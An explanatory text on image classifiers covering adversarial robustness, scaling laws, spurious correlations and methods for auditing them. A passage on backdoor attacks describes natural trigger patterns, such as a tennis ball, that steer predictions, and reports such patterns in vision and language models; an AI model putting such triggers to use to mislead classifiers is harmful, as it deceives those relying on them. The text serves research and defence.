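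The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of image. If every pixel is either black or white, a classifier can undo a small attack by rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough for robust learning too if the classifier includes this rounding step. Handwritten digits are almost black and white, and a similar step greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed to classify them robustly. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

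Experiments on real images support the main prediction. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified its training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was about 87%, so its robustness carried over to new images much less well than its ordinary accuracy did. Another experiment used more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, enough to show when more data stopped helping. Ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

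### Unlabelled and generated images

Labelling millions of photographs by hand is expensive, but an ordinary classifier can label new ones fairly accurately. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, ordinary accuracy takes few labelled examples and robust accuracy takes many more, so these automatic labels could help train a robust classifier. A 2019 network that was also trained on unlabelled photographs has a robust accuracy of 59.5% on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues had reported 47% a year earlier, although the test attacks were different.

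Image generators can supply more data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained the same network on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and images from a pool of 50 million generated ones. Perturbations were limited to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. To save computing time, they tested these networks with a single 40-step attack instead of the full AutoAttack.

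| Share of generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Training on generated images raised robust accuracy by up to 17 points and ordinary accuracy by about the same amount. The network was a vision transformer, which overfits easily on small datasets, so other networks might gain less.

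More data can put adversarial training at a disadvantage in accuracy on ordinary images. Tsipras and colleagues compared it with standard training on datasets of increasing size. With few images, adversarial training improved accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. With more images the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than the standard ones.

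The dogs and cats model offers an explanation. With 100 examples, the weak features give only 81% accuracy, so a classifier does better to ignore them and use the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time. With 1,000 examples, the weak features reach 98%, and a classifier that ignores them loses accuracy. The adversarially trained networks fell behind because standard training gained more from the extra data, not because the extra images made them worse than before.

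### How far adversarial training can scale

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on the amount and quality of the data and the size of the network. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, some of which produced much more realistic images than others.

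One of the equations that they fitted to the results has the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here *L* is the combined loss on ordinary and attacked versions of the test images, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the dataset grows, and *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Adding data to a network of fixed size therefore reduces only the second term. With realistic images, it was most efficient to increase the size of the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

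The limit depended on image quality. The equation gave a remaining loss of 0.56 for one of the better generators and 0.48 for hypothetical images that matched the real ones perfectly. Networks trained on less realistic images started to overfit sooner, so adding more of those images helped less.

Bartoldson and colleagues used these results to plan larger training runs. The previous record for robust accuracy was 71.07%. With about the same amount of computing as that record holder, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%. Their best network, trained on 300 million different generated images, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255.

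The equations predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, matching their estimate of human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their best network took somewhat more than 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so the 10<sup>30</sup> figure extends the fitted trend almost a billionfold. That figure applies only to the training methods and type of network they tested, and a more efficient method could need fewer operations.

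Later results on the same test have been only slightly better. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the score from 73.71% to 75.28% without new training images. It blocked small variations in the trained network's internal features, on the theory that attackers exploit these variations while ordinary classification hardly needs them. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% by training a larger vision transformer for longer. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists 75.28% as the highest score among RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models for this budget, although the newest of those models date from 2024.

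Adversarially trained networks are also still less accurate on unaltered images. The network with the 75.28% score classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best standard classifier in Bunzel's comparison. The two networks also differ in design, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Part of the predicted ceiling may come from the test itself. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the original label, but an attack can change a small image so much that the label no longer fits. In CIFAR-10, changing every value by eight brightness steps can be enough to make a blurry horse look like something else.

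To find out how often this happens, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three of the researchers and OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to classify them. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label.

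| | All attacked images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimate of 90.46% assumes that people would correctly classify every image the network got right. It is close to the ceiling the equations predicted, which suggests that invalid images explain much of that limit. They explain much less of the current shortfall, since the network is still 17 points behind people when those images are left out.

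Three raters from one research team are a very small sample. They also misclassified some of the unaltered images, so the attack did not cause every invalid image. The attacks targeted the network rather than the raters, who might be less accurate if someone could design images to mislead them in the same way.

### Arguments from high-dimensional geometry

Some researchers have argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable because images have so many dimensions. In a 2018 analysis discussed by Schmidt and colleagues, Gilmer and others studied an artificial dataset on which even a small ordinary error rate led to a large adversarial error rate.

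To illustrate the basic argument, suppose that an image's 150,528 values vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that a classifier gets 1% of such images wrong. By a theorem about bell-shaped distributions, at least half of all images lie within 2.33 standard deviations of the region where the classifier fails, whatever that region's shape. That distance is 0.58 in the L2 norm, while two random images are typically about 137 apart. A change of this size, spread evenly over the image, would alter each value by less than half a brightness step.

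More data would help very little here. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million would increase the distance from an image to the nearest error only from 0.58 to 1.19. Most images would be close to an error as long as the classifier made any.

But real images don't vary in this way. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) mentions evidence that real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. If the imaginary images had the same total variation but varied in only 40 independent directions, the same theorem would guarantee a mistake only within a distance of about 36, or roughly 23 brightness steps per value. A change that large is often visible, so the theorem would no longer show that an imperceptible attack must exist.

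An attacker can still move an image off this surface, in directions in which ordinary images never vary, so the objection does not show that classifiers are safe. The theorem does not cover how a classifier responds to such images, which depends on its training and design. The low dimension of real images therefore weakens the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable, but it does not provide a way to prevent them.

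Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved limits on the robustness of any classifier. Schmidt and colleagues also object that these limits apply to human vision, so they cannot explain why networks do so much worse than people, who easily recognise many of the images that fool networks. The CIFAR-10 experiment supports this objection, since the adversarially trained network withstood attacks on almost all its training images and failed mainly on new ones.

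## How do the two failures differ?

A background stops predicting the label when the setting changes. A non-robust feature goes on predicting it, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small to notice. Two questions therefore separate the failures, and all four combinations of answers are possible:

| Cue | Does it still predict the label in use? | Does it survive a change within the budget? |
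|---|---|---|
| Shape of the object | Yes | Yes |
| Non-robust feature | Yes | No |
| Background | No | Yes |
| Faint trace of the camera or scanner | No | No |

A classifier that relies on pasture to recognize cows can fail when a cow stands on a beach, even though an attacker who may change each pixel value by only eight brightness steps cannot turn a pasture into a beach. A camera trace, such as the slight pattern that image compression leaves, stops predicting the label when people use other cameras, and a slight change to the image can also remove it.

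The answers depend on where people use the classifier and how much an attacker can change the image. A farmer whose cameras only record cows on grass could rely on the grass as a cue, and an attacker who can repaint the whole picture can remove any cue. The table also describes the cues, not how a particular network detects them. A network may detect a pasture by its fine texture, and an attacker could then change which background it detects without visibly changing the grass.

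The definition of a useful feature makes the difference exact. Let *D* be the training collection and *D*′ the images that the classifier meets in use. A feature *f* still predicts the label in use if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

A feature survives a change of collection if it still correlates with the label on average in the new collection, where the images are unaltered. It survives an attack if it meets the earlier condition for a robustly useful feature, meaning that it still correlates with the label on average in the original collection *D* when every image is altered in the worst permitted way.

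Either change can reverse a cue almost completely. A background that matches the animal in 95% of the training images has a usefulness of 0.90. If it matches in only 10% of the images the classifier is later used on, its usefulness falls to −0.80. The faint measurement in the earlier dog-and-cat example was almost as useful on the training images, at 0.89, and an attacker could reduce that to −0.89.

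### Triggers and remedies

A classifier that relies on backgrounds makes errors when the mix of images changes, even if every image is an ordinary photograph and nobody intends the errors. Adversarial examples require a person or program to choose the direction in which the image changes, because the effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

A developer can detect a classifier's reliance on backgrounds by sorting unaltered photographs by background and comparing accuracy across the groups, provided that some photographs show the object in an unusual place. Accuracy on unaltered photographs is much less informative about adversarial vulnerability, which a developer can measure only by running an attack.

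The remedies also require different information. In a collection where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, "cow shape means cow" and "grass means cow" fit every image equally well. No analysis of those images and labels can show which rule will hold elsewhere. Someone has to supply that knowledge by identifying the background as irrelevant or adding photographs that break the link. Fragility is easier to check, because once someone has set a limit on the size of the changes, a computer can search the same images for changes that cause errors. Adversarial training therefore works without anyone naming the fragile patterns.

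But choosing the budget takes knowledge too, because protection against one kind of change may not extend to another. In *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) trained networks on handwritten digits shifted in only one direction, either vertically or horizontally. Compared with networks trained only on centred digits, these networks were more robust to shifts in the same direction but less robust to shifts in the other.

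### The claim that both failures have one cause

Some researchers argue that adversarial vulnerability is itself a reliance on spurious correlations. Zhang, Zhang and Li treat an image as the product of several causes. For a handwritten digit, these include the digit itself, the writer's style and things that someone could alter, such as the digit's position. A valid attack changes only the alterable causes, so the correct label stays the same. How the causes produce an image also stays the same, so a classifier that had learned this could work out what the attacker had changed and allow for it. Ordinary networks overfit to causes that are irrelevant to the label, and attackers exploit this.

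They built a classifier on this principle and adapted it to unlabeled shifted digits. Adapting to horizontal shifts also made it more accurate on vertical ones, as the theory predicts. But shifting a digit changes the image visibly and by more than a small norm budget allows, so this result is only indirect evidence about imperceptible perturbations.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, make the argument for small perturbations, in five steps:

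1. Every cause of a photograph belongs either to its content, such as the animal, or to its style, such as the lighting. Content and style are statistically independent.
2. Only the content determines the label.
3. Once the image is given, style and label are nevertheless correlated.
4. A small perturbation cannot change the style much, so an attack must work by changing this correlation.
5. Networks are therefore vulnerable because they rely too much on a correlation between style and label, which is spurious because style does not cause the label.

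The correlation in step 3 can seem odd, since style and content are independent. Suppose that dogs have pale coats, cats have dark coats, and the light is equally likely to be bright or dim for either. A photograph of medium brightness could show a cat in bright light or a dog in dim light. Someone who learns that the light was bright can conclude that the animal is a cat, even though the light doesn't affect which animal is there.

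The coat example differs from Waterbirds, where the background alone predicts the type of bird. Allowing for the light is correct in the coat example and will work wherever dogs are pale and cats are dark, so relying on this kind of correlation is not necessarily a mistake.

The assumption that style and content are independent also fits poorly with the evidence for non-robust features. If the two are independent and only content determines the label, a pattern that depends only on style cannot predict the label on ordinary images. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues isolated do predict it, so they must carry some content. *CausalAdv* cites that experiment as support, arguing that networks can do well without using the genuine content, but its own premises make this hard to explain.

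Other versions of the causal theory make different assumptions. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* treats style as a common cause of the image and the network's prediction. Zhang, Zhang and Li allow that the label may influence the alterable causes, or that both may have a common cause, in which case a nuisance factor could predict the label by itself. *CausalAdv* bases its causal diagram on background knowledge, because learning one from data as complex as images is difficult. The theory therefore depends on assumptions that nobody has checked against the data.

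Zhang, Gong and colleagues also used their theory to design a training method, which adds a term for the correlation between style and label to adversarial training. Without that term, one version is identical to the method of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the term raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.6% to 51.6%. Adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised robust accuracy from 52.5% to 54.1%.

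These gains are useful but do not establish what causes the vulnerability. Most of the robustness came from adversarial training, which does not use a concept of style. The method also estimates style indirectly, from directions in the network's internal features that the label output does not use, so the extra term could help for reasons unrelated to style.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

Ilyas and colleagues take the opposite view, that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that do predict the label. They conclude from the relabelling experiment that these patterns are not accidents of a limited training set. They call the problem "human-centric" because only people's expectations make a fragile pattern a worse cue than an ear or a tail.

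Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "spurious". *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines a spurious correlation as one between two things that are not causally related. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data change.

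Researchers also use the word "spurious" in other ways. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) sorted publications by what they treated as wrong with such correlations. The most common concern was that the correlation might not generalise (44%), followed by concerns that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or differed from how people would do the task (18%). The figures add up to more than 100% because some publications fell into several categories.

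A cue can be spurious in one sense but not the other. A chest tube does not cause a collapsed lung, but it accompanies one at any hospital. The side view of a car shows part of the car's real shape, but side views are not typical of every image collection.

Non-robust features might be spurious in the causal sense and still predict the label everywhere. The causal theory is therefore compatible with the result of the relabelling experiment, and Ilyas and colleagues can accept that people would not want a classifier to use these patterns. Whether fragile patterns are causally spurious has no general answer, since one may be a fine detail of the object, such as the texture of a dog's nose.

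The relabelling experiment cannot show whether the patterns also predict the label on images from another source, because its test images came from the same collection as its training images. A background that correlates with the label in that collection would pass the same test. The table's "yes" for non-robust features is therefore well supported for new images from the same source, but less certain for other sources. A direct test would be to train a network on the relabelled images and evaluate it on photographs of the same classes from a separate collection.

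The choice of remedy depends on how widely the patterns hold. Adding images from many sources should weaken patterns that hold only within one collection. If the patterns hold everywhere, more varied images would reinforce them, and only training that penalises fragility would stop a network from using them. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, which is evidence against treating the two failures as one, since reducing one should also reduce the other if they shared a cause.

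Li and colleagues doubt that non-robust features are truly useful. They compare these features to a meaningless pattern that someone planted in the training images, which also predicts the label without being part of the object. The comparison shows why predicting the label is a weak test of whether a feature is genuine, but it does not show that non-robust features come from the same kind of accident.

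### Camera traces

Photographs contain traces of the camera and of later processing that people rarely notice. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that these traces correlate with the subject of the picture in large training collections. In LAION, a collection of captioned web images, photographers tended to use longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land. In ImageNet, compression settings were weakly linked to labels (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). The link was 0.067 in a larger version of ImageNet, and networks trained on that version were more sensitive to the traces.

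The two versions of ImageNet differ in other ways, so Stojnić and colleagues also controlled the link between compression and class directly. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each class and varied the share of training images that followed this rule. As the share rose, a ResNet50 became more accurate on test images that followed the same rule and less accurate on the original test images. Weak links caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. A classifier that relies on backgrounds behaves the same way, but a person looking at these images would not see the compression cue.

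Another test showed that image processing can influence a classification even when the objects stay the same. The researchers classified each test image by finding the most similar images in a labelled set. In one condition, only labelled images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image. They then reversed this, so that only images of the other classes had the same compression. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions measures how much compression affects classification, and it grew with the strength of the link between compression and class in training.

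The study did not set a perturbation budget, so the table's claim that camera traces do not survive small changes is an inference. The claim fits compression traces better than some others. The aperture, for example, affects how sharp the background looks, which an attacker could not easily change within a small budget. Training on blurred images made networks less sensitive to processing but had little effect on their sensitivity to camera settings. Training with a combination of blur, colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both sensitivities.

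Camera traces also make the two theories harder to tell apart. A compression trace that correlated with the label throughout CIFAR-10 would predict the label on new test images and could be easy to reverse. If so, it would meet the definition of a non-robust feature and also be an accident of data collection. Nobody has established how many non-robust features are like this.

Whether a trace is spurious also depends on the task. Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity to such traces partly explains why some networks are good at recognising computer-generated images. In that task, the label describes how the image was made.

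### Patterns in only a few training images

Backgrounds influence a classifier because they appear with the label in many training images, but a network can also learn to associate a feature with a label from very few images. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri added an artificial pattern to a small number of training images from one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than ten percentage points. For some patterns, one to three training images were enough to produce a clear increase.

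Accuracy fell significantly on test images with the pattern but hardly changed on ordinary ones. An ordinary test would almost certainly miss the problem. If 3 of 50,000 training images contain a pattern, a test set of 10,000 images from the same source will contain 0.6 such images on average, which is too few to estimate worst-group accuracy.

The average correlation is also tiny. With ten equally common classes, a pattern that appears in three images of one class and nowhere else has a correlation of only about 0.02 with that class. But every training image with the pattern belongs to that class, so the pattern can help a network fit every training image. Such a pattern belongs with backgrounds in the table, because it does not predict the label after training and a small change does not necessarily remove it. Unlike backgrounds, it was also barely correlated with the label in training.

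The same thing can happen with real photographs. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri describe an earlier case where a training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The resulting classifier rated any picture with a pink background as more likely to be Tony Blair. Balancing the groups would be impractical here because so few images contain the pattern. Adding random noise to the training images and penalising large weights both reduced the effect, and neither requires knowing what the pattern is.

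### Natural patterns that an attacker can exploit

In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training images so that the trained classifier predicts a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show that an attacker may not need to plant anything, because adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made a prediction of "deer" more likely.

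A tennis ball is a genuine feature of its own class, and so is a pair of antlers. The altered picture does contain a tennis ball, and the classifier's prediction counts as wrong partly because each image has only one correct label. So even a cue that gets a "yes" to both questions in the table can let an attacker change the prediction. The attacker does this by adding visible evidence for another class, which a small norm budget does not allow.

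Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted pattern from a natural one, because both are features that correlate with a label in the training images. Finding a planted pattern is then the same kind of problem as finding a misleading background, and nobody can tell from the images alone which features people would want to remove.

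Exploitable natural patterns seem to be common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found at least one such pattern in each of the 56 normally trained vision and language models they examined. They attribute the patterns mainly to the composition of the datasets, and partly to the models' design and training.

These attacks differ from most adversarial examples in two ways. The same alteration works on many images, whereas an ordinary attack usually requires calculating a new one for each image. The alteration may also be visible, as long as people still recognise the original object. Tao and colleagues point out that protection against small perturbations therefore does little to stop these attacks. A classifier could have high robust accuracy within its perturbation budget and still be easy to mislead this way.

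The most recent evidence links such attacks directly to dataset bias. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly correlated with particular labels, using statistical controls to exclude chance correlations. Adding the remaining patterns to images shifted models' predictions in the expected direction. The effects were more targeted than those of general image damage and carried over to models of different designs.

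Most adversarial attacks start from a model's responses, but Mandal and colleagues derived these patterns from the data. Their results suggest that some weaknesses come from the dataset rather than from one model's peculiarities, though they do not establish what share of adversarial examples arises this way. Mandal and colleagues recommend that dataset auditors treat spurious correlations as possible openings for an attacker as well as sources of bias.

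## How can reliance on a spurious feature be detected?

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular feature, such as the background, can test this directly by comparing the classifier's predictions on images with and without that feature. An auditor with no particular feature in mind must first search for candidates, usually in the classifier's errors or its internal features. Someone must then judge whether each candidate is spurious.

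### Accuracy by group

The simplest test is to compute the classifier's accuracy in each group of test images. This requires someone to label the suspected feature in every image, and the rarest group must have enough images to estimate its accuracy reliably.

If ten of 2,000 test images (0.5%) are conflicting, a classifier that gets all ten wrong scores only 0.5 percentage points lower than one that gets all ten right. At about 99% accuracy, chance alone can move the score on a test of this size by about 0.4 points either way, so the failure would be easy to miss.

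Grouping the images reveals such a complete failure, because a classifier that gets none of ten right probably has a true accuracy below about 31% on conflicting images. Partial failures are harder to measure. If the classifier got 60% of the conflicting images right, the auditor could conclude the following:

| Conflicting images | Test set needed if 0.5% are conflicting | Likely range of the true accuracy (95% confidence) |
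|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 26% to 88% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 50% to 70% |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 57% to 63% |

It is usually easier to look for conflicting images deliberately. Waterbirds does this with a test set in which the background matches the bird in only half of the images. The CelebA test set is much less balanced, with 180 blond men and 9,767 women who are not blond. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 95.3% on CelebA and a worst-group accuracy of 43.4%. In a group of 180 images, a score of 43.4% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

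Checking many suspected features creates false alarms. If a classifier is 90% accurate in each of 50 groups of ten images, it has a 47% chance of scoring 60% or less in at least one of them. An auditor should therefore confirm a bad result on new images.

### Adding or removing the feature

Editing an image to add or remove the feature takes fewer photographs, because each one serves as its own comparison. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score for a feature that goes with class *k*:

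$$\text{score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x \text{ with the feature}) = k \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \ne k\big)$$

Here *x* is an image without the feature and ŷ is the classifier's answer. The score is the share of images not assigned to class *k* that the classifier reassigns to *k* once the feature is added. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on the feature if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every feature and class they tested.

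An edited image can also mislead a classifier simply because it looks unnatural, a problem that the background gap largely avoids.

Testing a classifier on images from another source doesn't require editing images or labeling the spurious feature. Such tests revealed the failures with X-rays and camera traps. However, the cause of a drop in accuracy can't be determined from the drop alone, and the test can miss reliance on a feature that is correlated with the label in both sources.

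### Heat maps and clusters of heat maps

When nobody suspects a particular feature, a common first step is to make a heat map, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score for a label and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the neurons that produced it:

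$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

*R*<sub>*j*</sub> is the part of the score assigned to neuron *j*, and *z*<sub>*ij*</sub> is what neuron *i* in the layer below contributed to neuron *j*. If a neuron has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 4.5 and 1.5. Once the calculation reaches the pixels, their shares add up to the original score.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network with an older type of classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both classifiers were accurate on horses. The deep network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse" but hardly changed the deep network's. Pasting the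 tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Thousands of heat maps are too many to study by hand, so the researchers also developed SpRAy, which sorts them automatically. It shrinks the heat maps to a common size and groups similar ones. It then looks for large gaps between eigenvalues, a series of numbers calculated from the heat maps' similarities. Large gaps indicate clearly separate groups, which a person then inspects. For the older classifier, SpRAy separated four ways of recognising a horse: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in upright pictures, and by the tag in wide pictures.

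SpRAy also showed that the deep network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the plain blue padding that the developers had added to the edges of photographs to make them square. The researchers had earlier missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

### Can people find a feature they do not suspect?

Adebayo and colleagues argue that explanations do not reliably reveal when a network depends on a spurious feature. They trained networks to rely on a feature they had planted: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The networks estimated age from hand X-rays, detected arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. Since the researchers knew what each network relied on, they could check whether an explanation revealed it.

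They tested four kinds of heat map and two other kinds of explanation, one that measures how much an answer depends on a user-supplied concept and one that lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

The heat maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but also did so for networks that ignored it. In the dog-breed task, the heat maps matched the tag's location with scores of 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on it and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal networks, where 1 is a perfect match. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network used it. When the test images did not contain the tag, the heat maps gave little sign of a problem. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

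In a further experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious features and gave the other no warning. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Biased model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Biased model, warned |
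|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received a warning and saw concept scores rejected the biased model. Without a warning, explanations lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is the middle of the scale.

The result does not rule out every use of explanations. Adebayo and colleagues did not test relevance propagation or SpRAy. Their test for unknown features also used images without the feature, which is a hard case. An auditor who looks at ten horse pictures has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag if a fifth of such pictures have one, but only a 5% chance if 0.5% do. But Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the padding, which supports the objection, at least for inspection by hand.

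*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a common measure of how well different kinds of explanation do this.

### Asking people to label what a network uses

Another approach is to extract the features that a network uses for each class and ask people whether each feature belongs to the object. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) did this with an adversarially trained ResNet50, because the features of such networks are easier for people to recognise.

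The network's second-to-last layer has 2,048 neurons. For each class, Singla and Feizi multiplied each neuron's average activation by its weight for that class and kept the five neurons with the largest products. Paid online workers saw the five images that activated a neuron most, heat maps of the relevant region, and versions of the images with the feature exaggerated. Five workers then voted on whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

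The workers judged 160 of 1,160 features in 232 ImageNet classes to be spurious. These 160 features were spread over 93 classes, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. The researchers had chosen classes on which existing models did especially well or badly, so these figures do not show how common the problem is across ImageNet.

Singla and Feizi then tested whether ordinary classifiers relied on the same features by adding random noise to the region of each feature. They didn't black out the regions because that would have produced images unlike any in training. A standard ResNet50 correctly identified 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise in a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

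This approach can find a spurious feature even when the classifier makes no errors on the available images. But it depends on cues that occupy a visible region, so Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss features such as a person's gender. Spurious features were more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked neurons, which suggests that inspecting more than five neurons per class would reveal more of them.

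### Does the feature alone trigger the class?

A network may use a spurious feature only as minor supporting evidence. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2022) looked for stronger reliance, where the feature alone produces the label. For example, a classifier labels an image of a bird feeder "hummingbird" even though the image contains no hummingbird.

Another method also starts with an adversarially trained network and each neuron's contribution to a class. It uses principal component analysis to find the combinations of these contributions that vary most among the class's training images, rather than examining neurons separately. Each combination tends to pick out a particular kind of picture. For hummingbirds, one picked out bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training images.

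The researchers started with a plain grey image and changed its pixels to increase a combination's response, which showed them what the combination responded to. If the resulting image showed a bird feeder but no bird, and the network confidently labelled it "hummingbird", the feature was probably harmful. A researcher examined the ten most promising combinations for every ImageNet class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

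Neuhaus and colleagues then searched for real photographs that showed the feature but not the object. Four classifiers labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Some of the pictures labelled "hummingbird" showed bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. An ordinary test may never reveal these errors, because a feeder without a hummingbird does not belong in the hummingbird class and may not appear in the test set.

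The researchers collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features to form a test set called Spurious ImageNet. For each class, they measured the AUC, which here is the chance that a classifier gives the class a higher probability on an image of that class than on an image showing only the spurious feature. A classifier that does not rely on the features should score 1.

| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
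|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | Standard ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then standard | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Two billion captioned web images, then standard | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| ViT-B | Standard ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then standard | 86.0% | 0.917 |

Training first on the larger version of ImageNet helped, perhaps because some of the spurious features, including bird feeders, have their own labels there. But even at a score of 0.91, the picture without the object ranks above the picture with it in about one comparison in eleven. The ConvNeXt-L trained on web images was the most accurate of the three on ImageNet, yet it relied more on spurious features than the one trained on the larger ImageNet.

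The test set included only photographs that at least two of four classifiers, one of them a smaller ConvNeXt, had mislabelled, so it probably exaggerates the problem for similar networks. Even so, testing on real photographs answers part of Adebayo and colleagues' objection, because an auditor can check whether the feature changes the classifier's prediction without having to trust a heat map.

### Searching for groups of errors

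An auditor who has labelled images and the classifier's answers can also look for errors with something in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated this search in three steps:

1. CLIP or a similar network turns each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists.
2. A clustering method groups images that are similar and also have the same correct label and the same prediction. An adjustable weight sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the similarity.
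3. The program compares each group's average with the average for its most common class and returns the phrase that best describes the difference.

The researchers tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which group the classifier did badly on. The settings covered photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. In tests on photographs where a spurious correlation had caused the errors, the first phrase Domino suggested named the group correctly 41% of the time.

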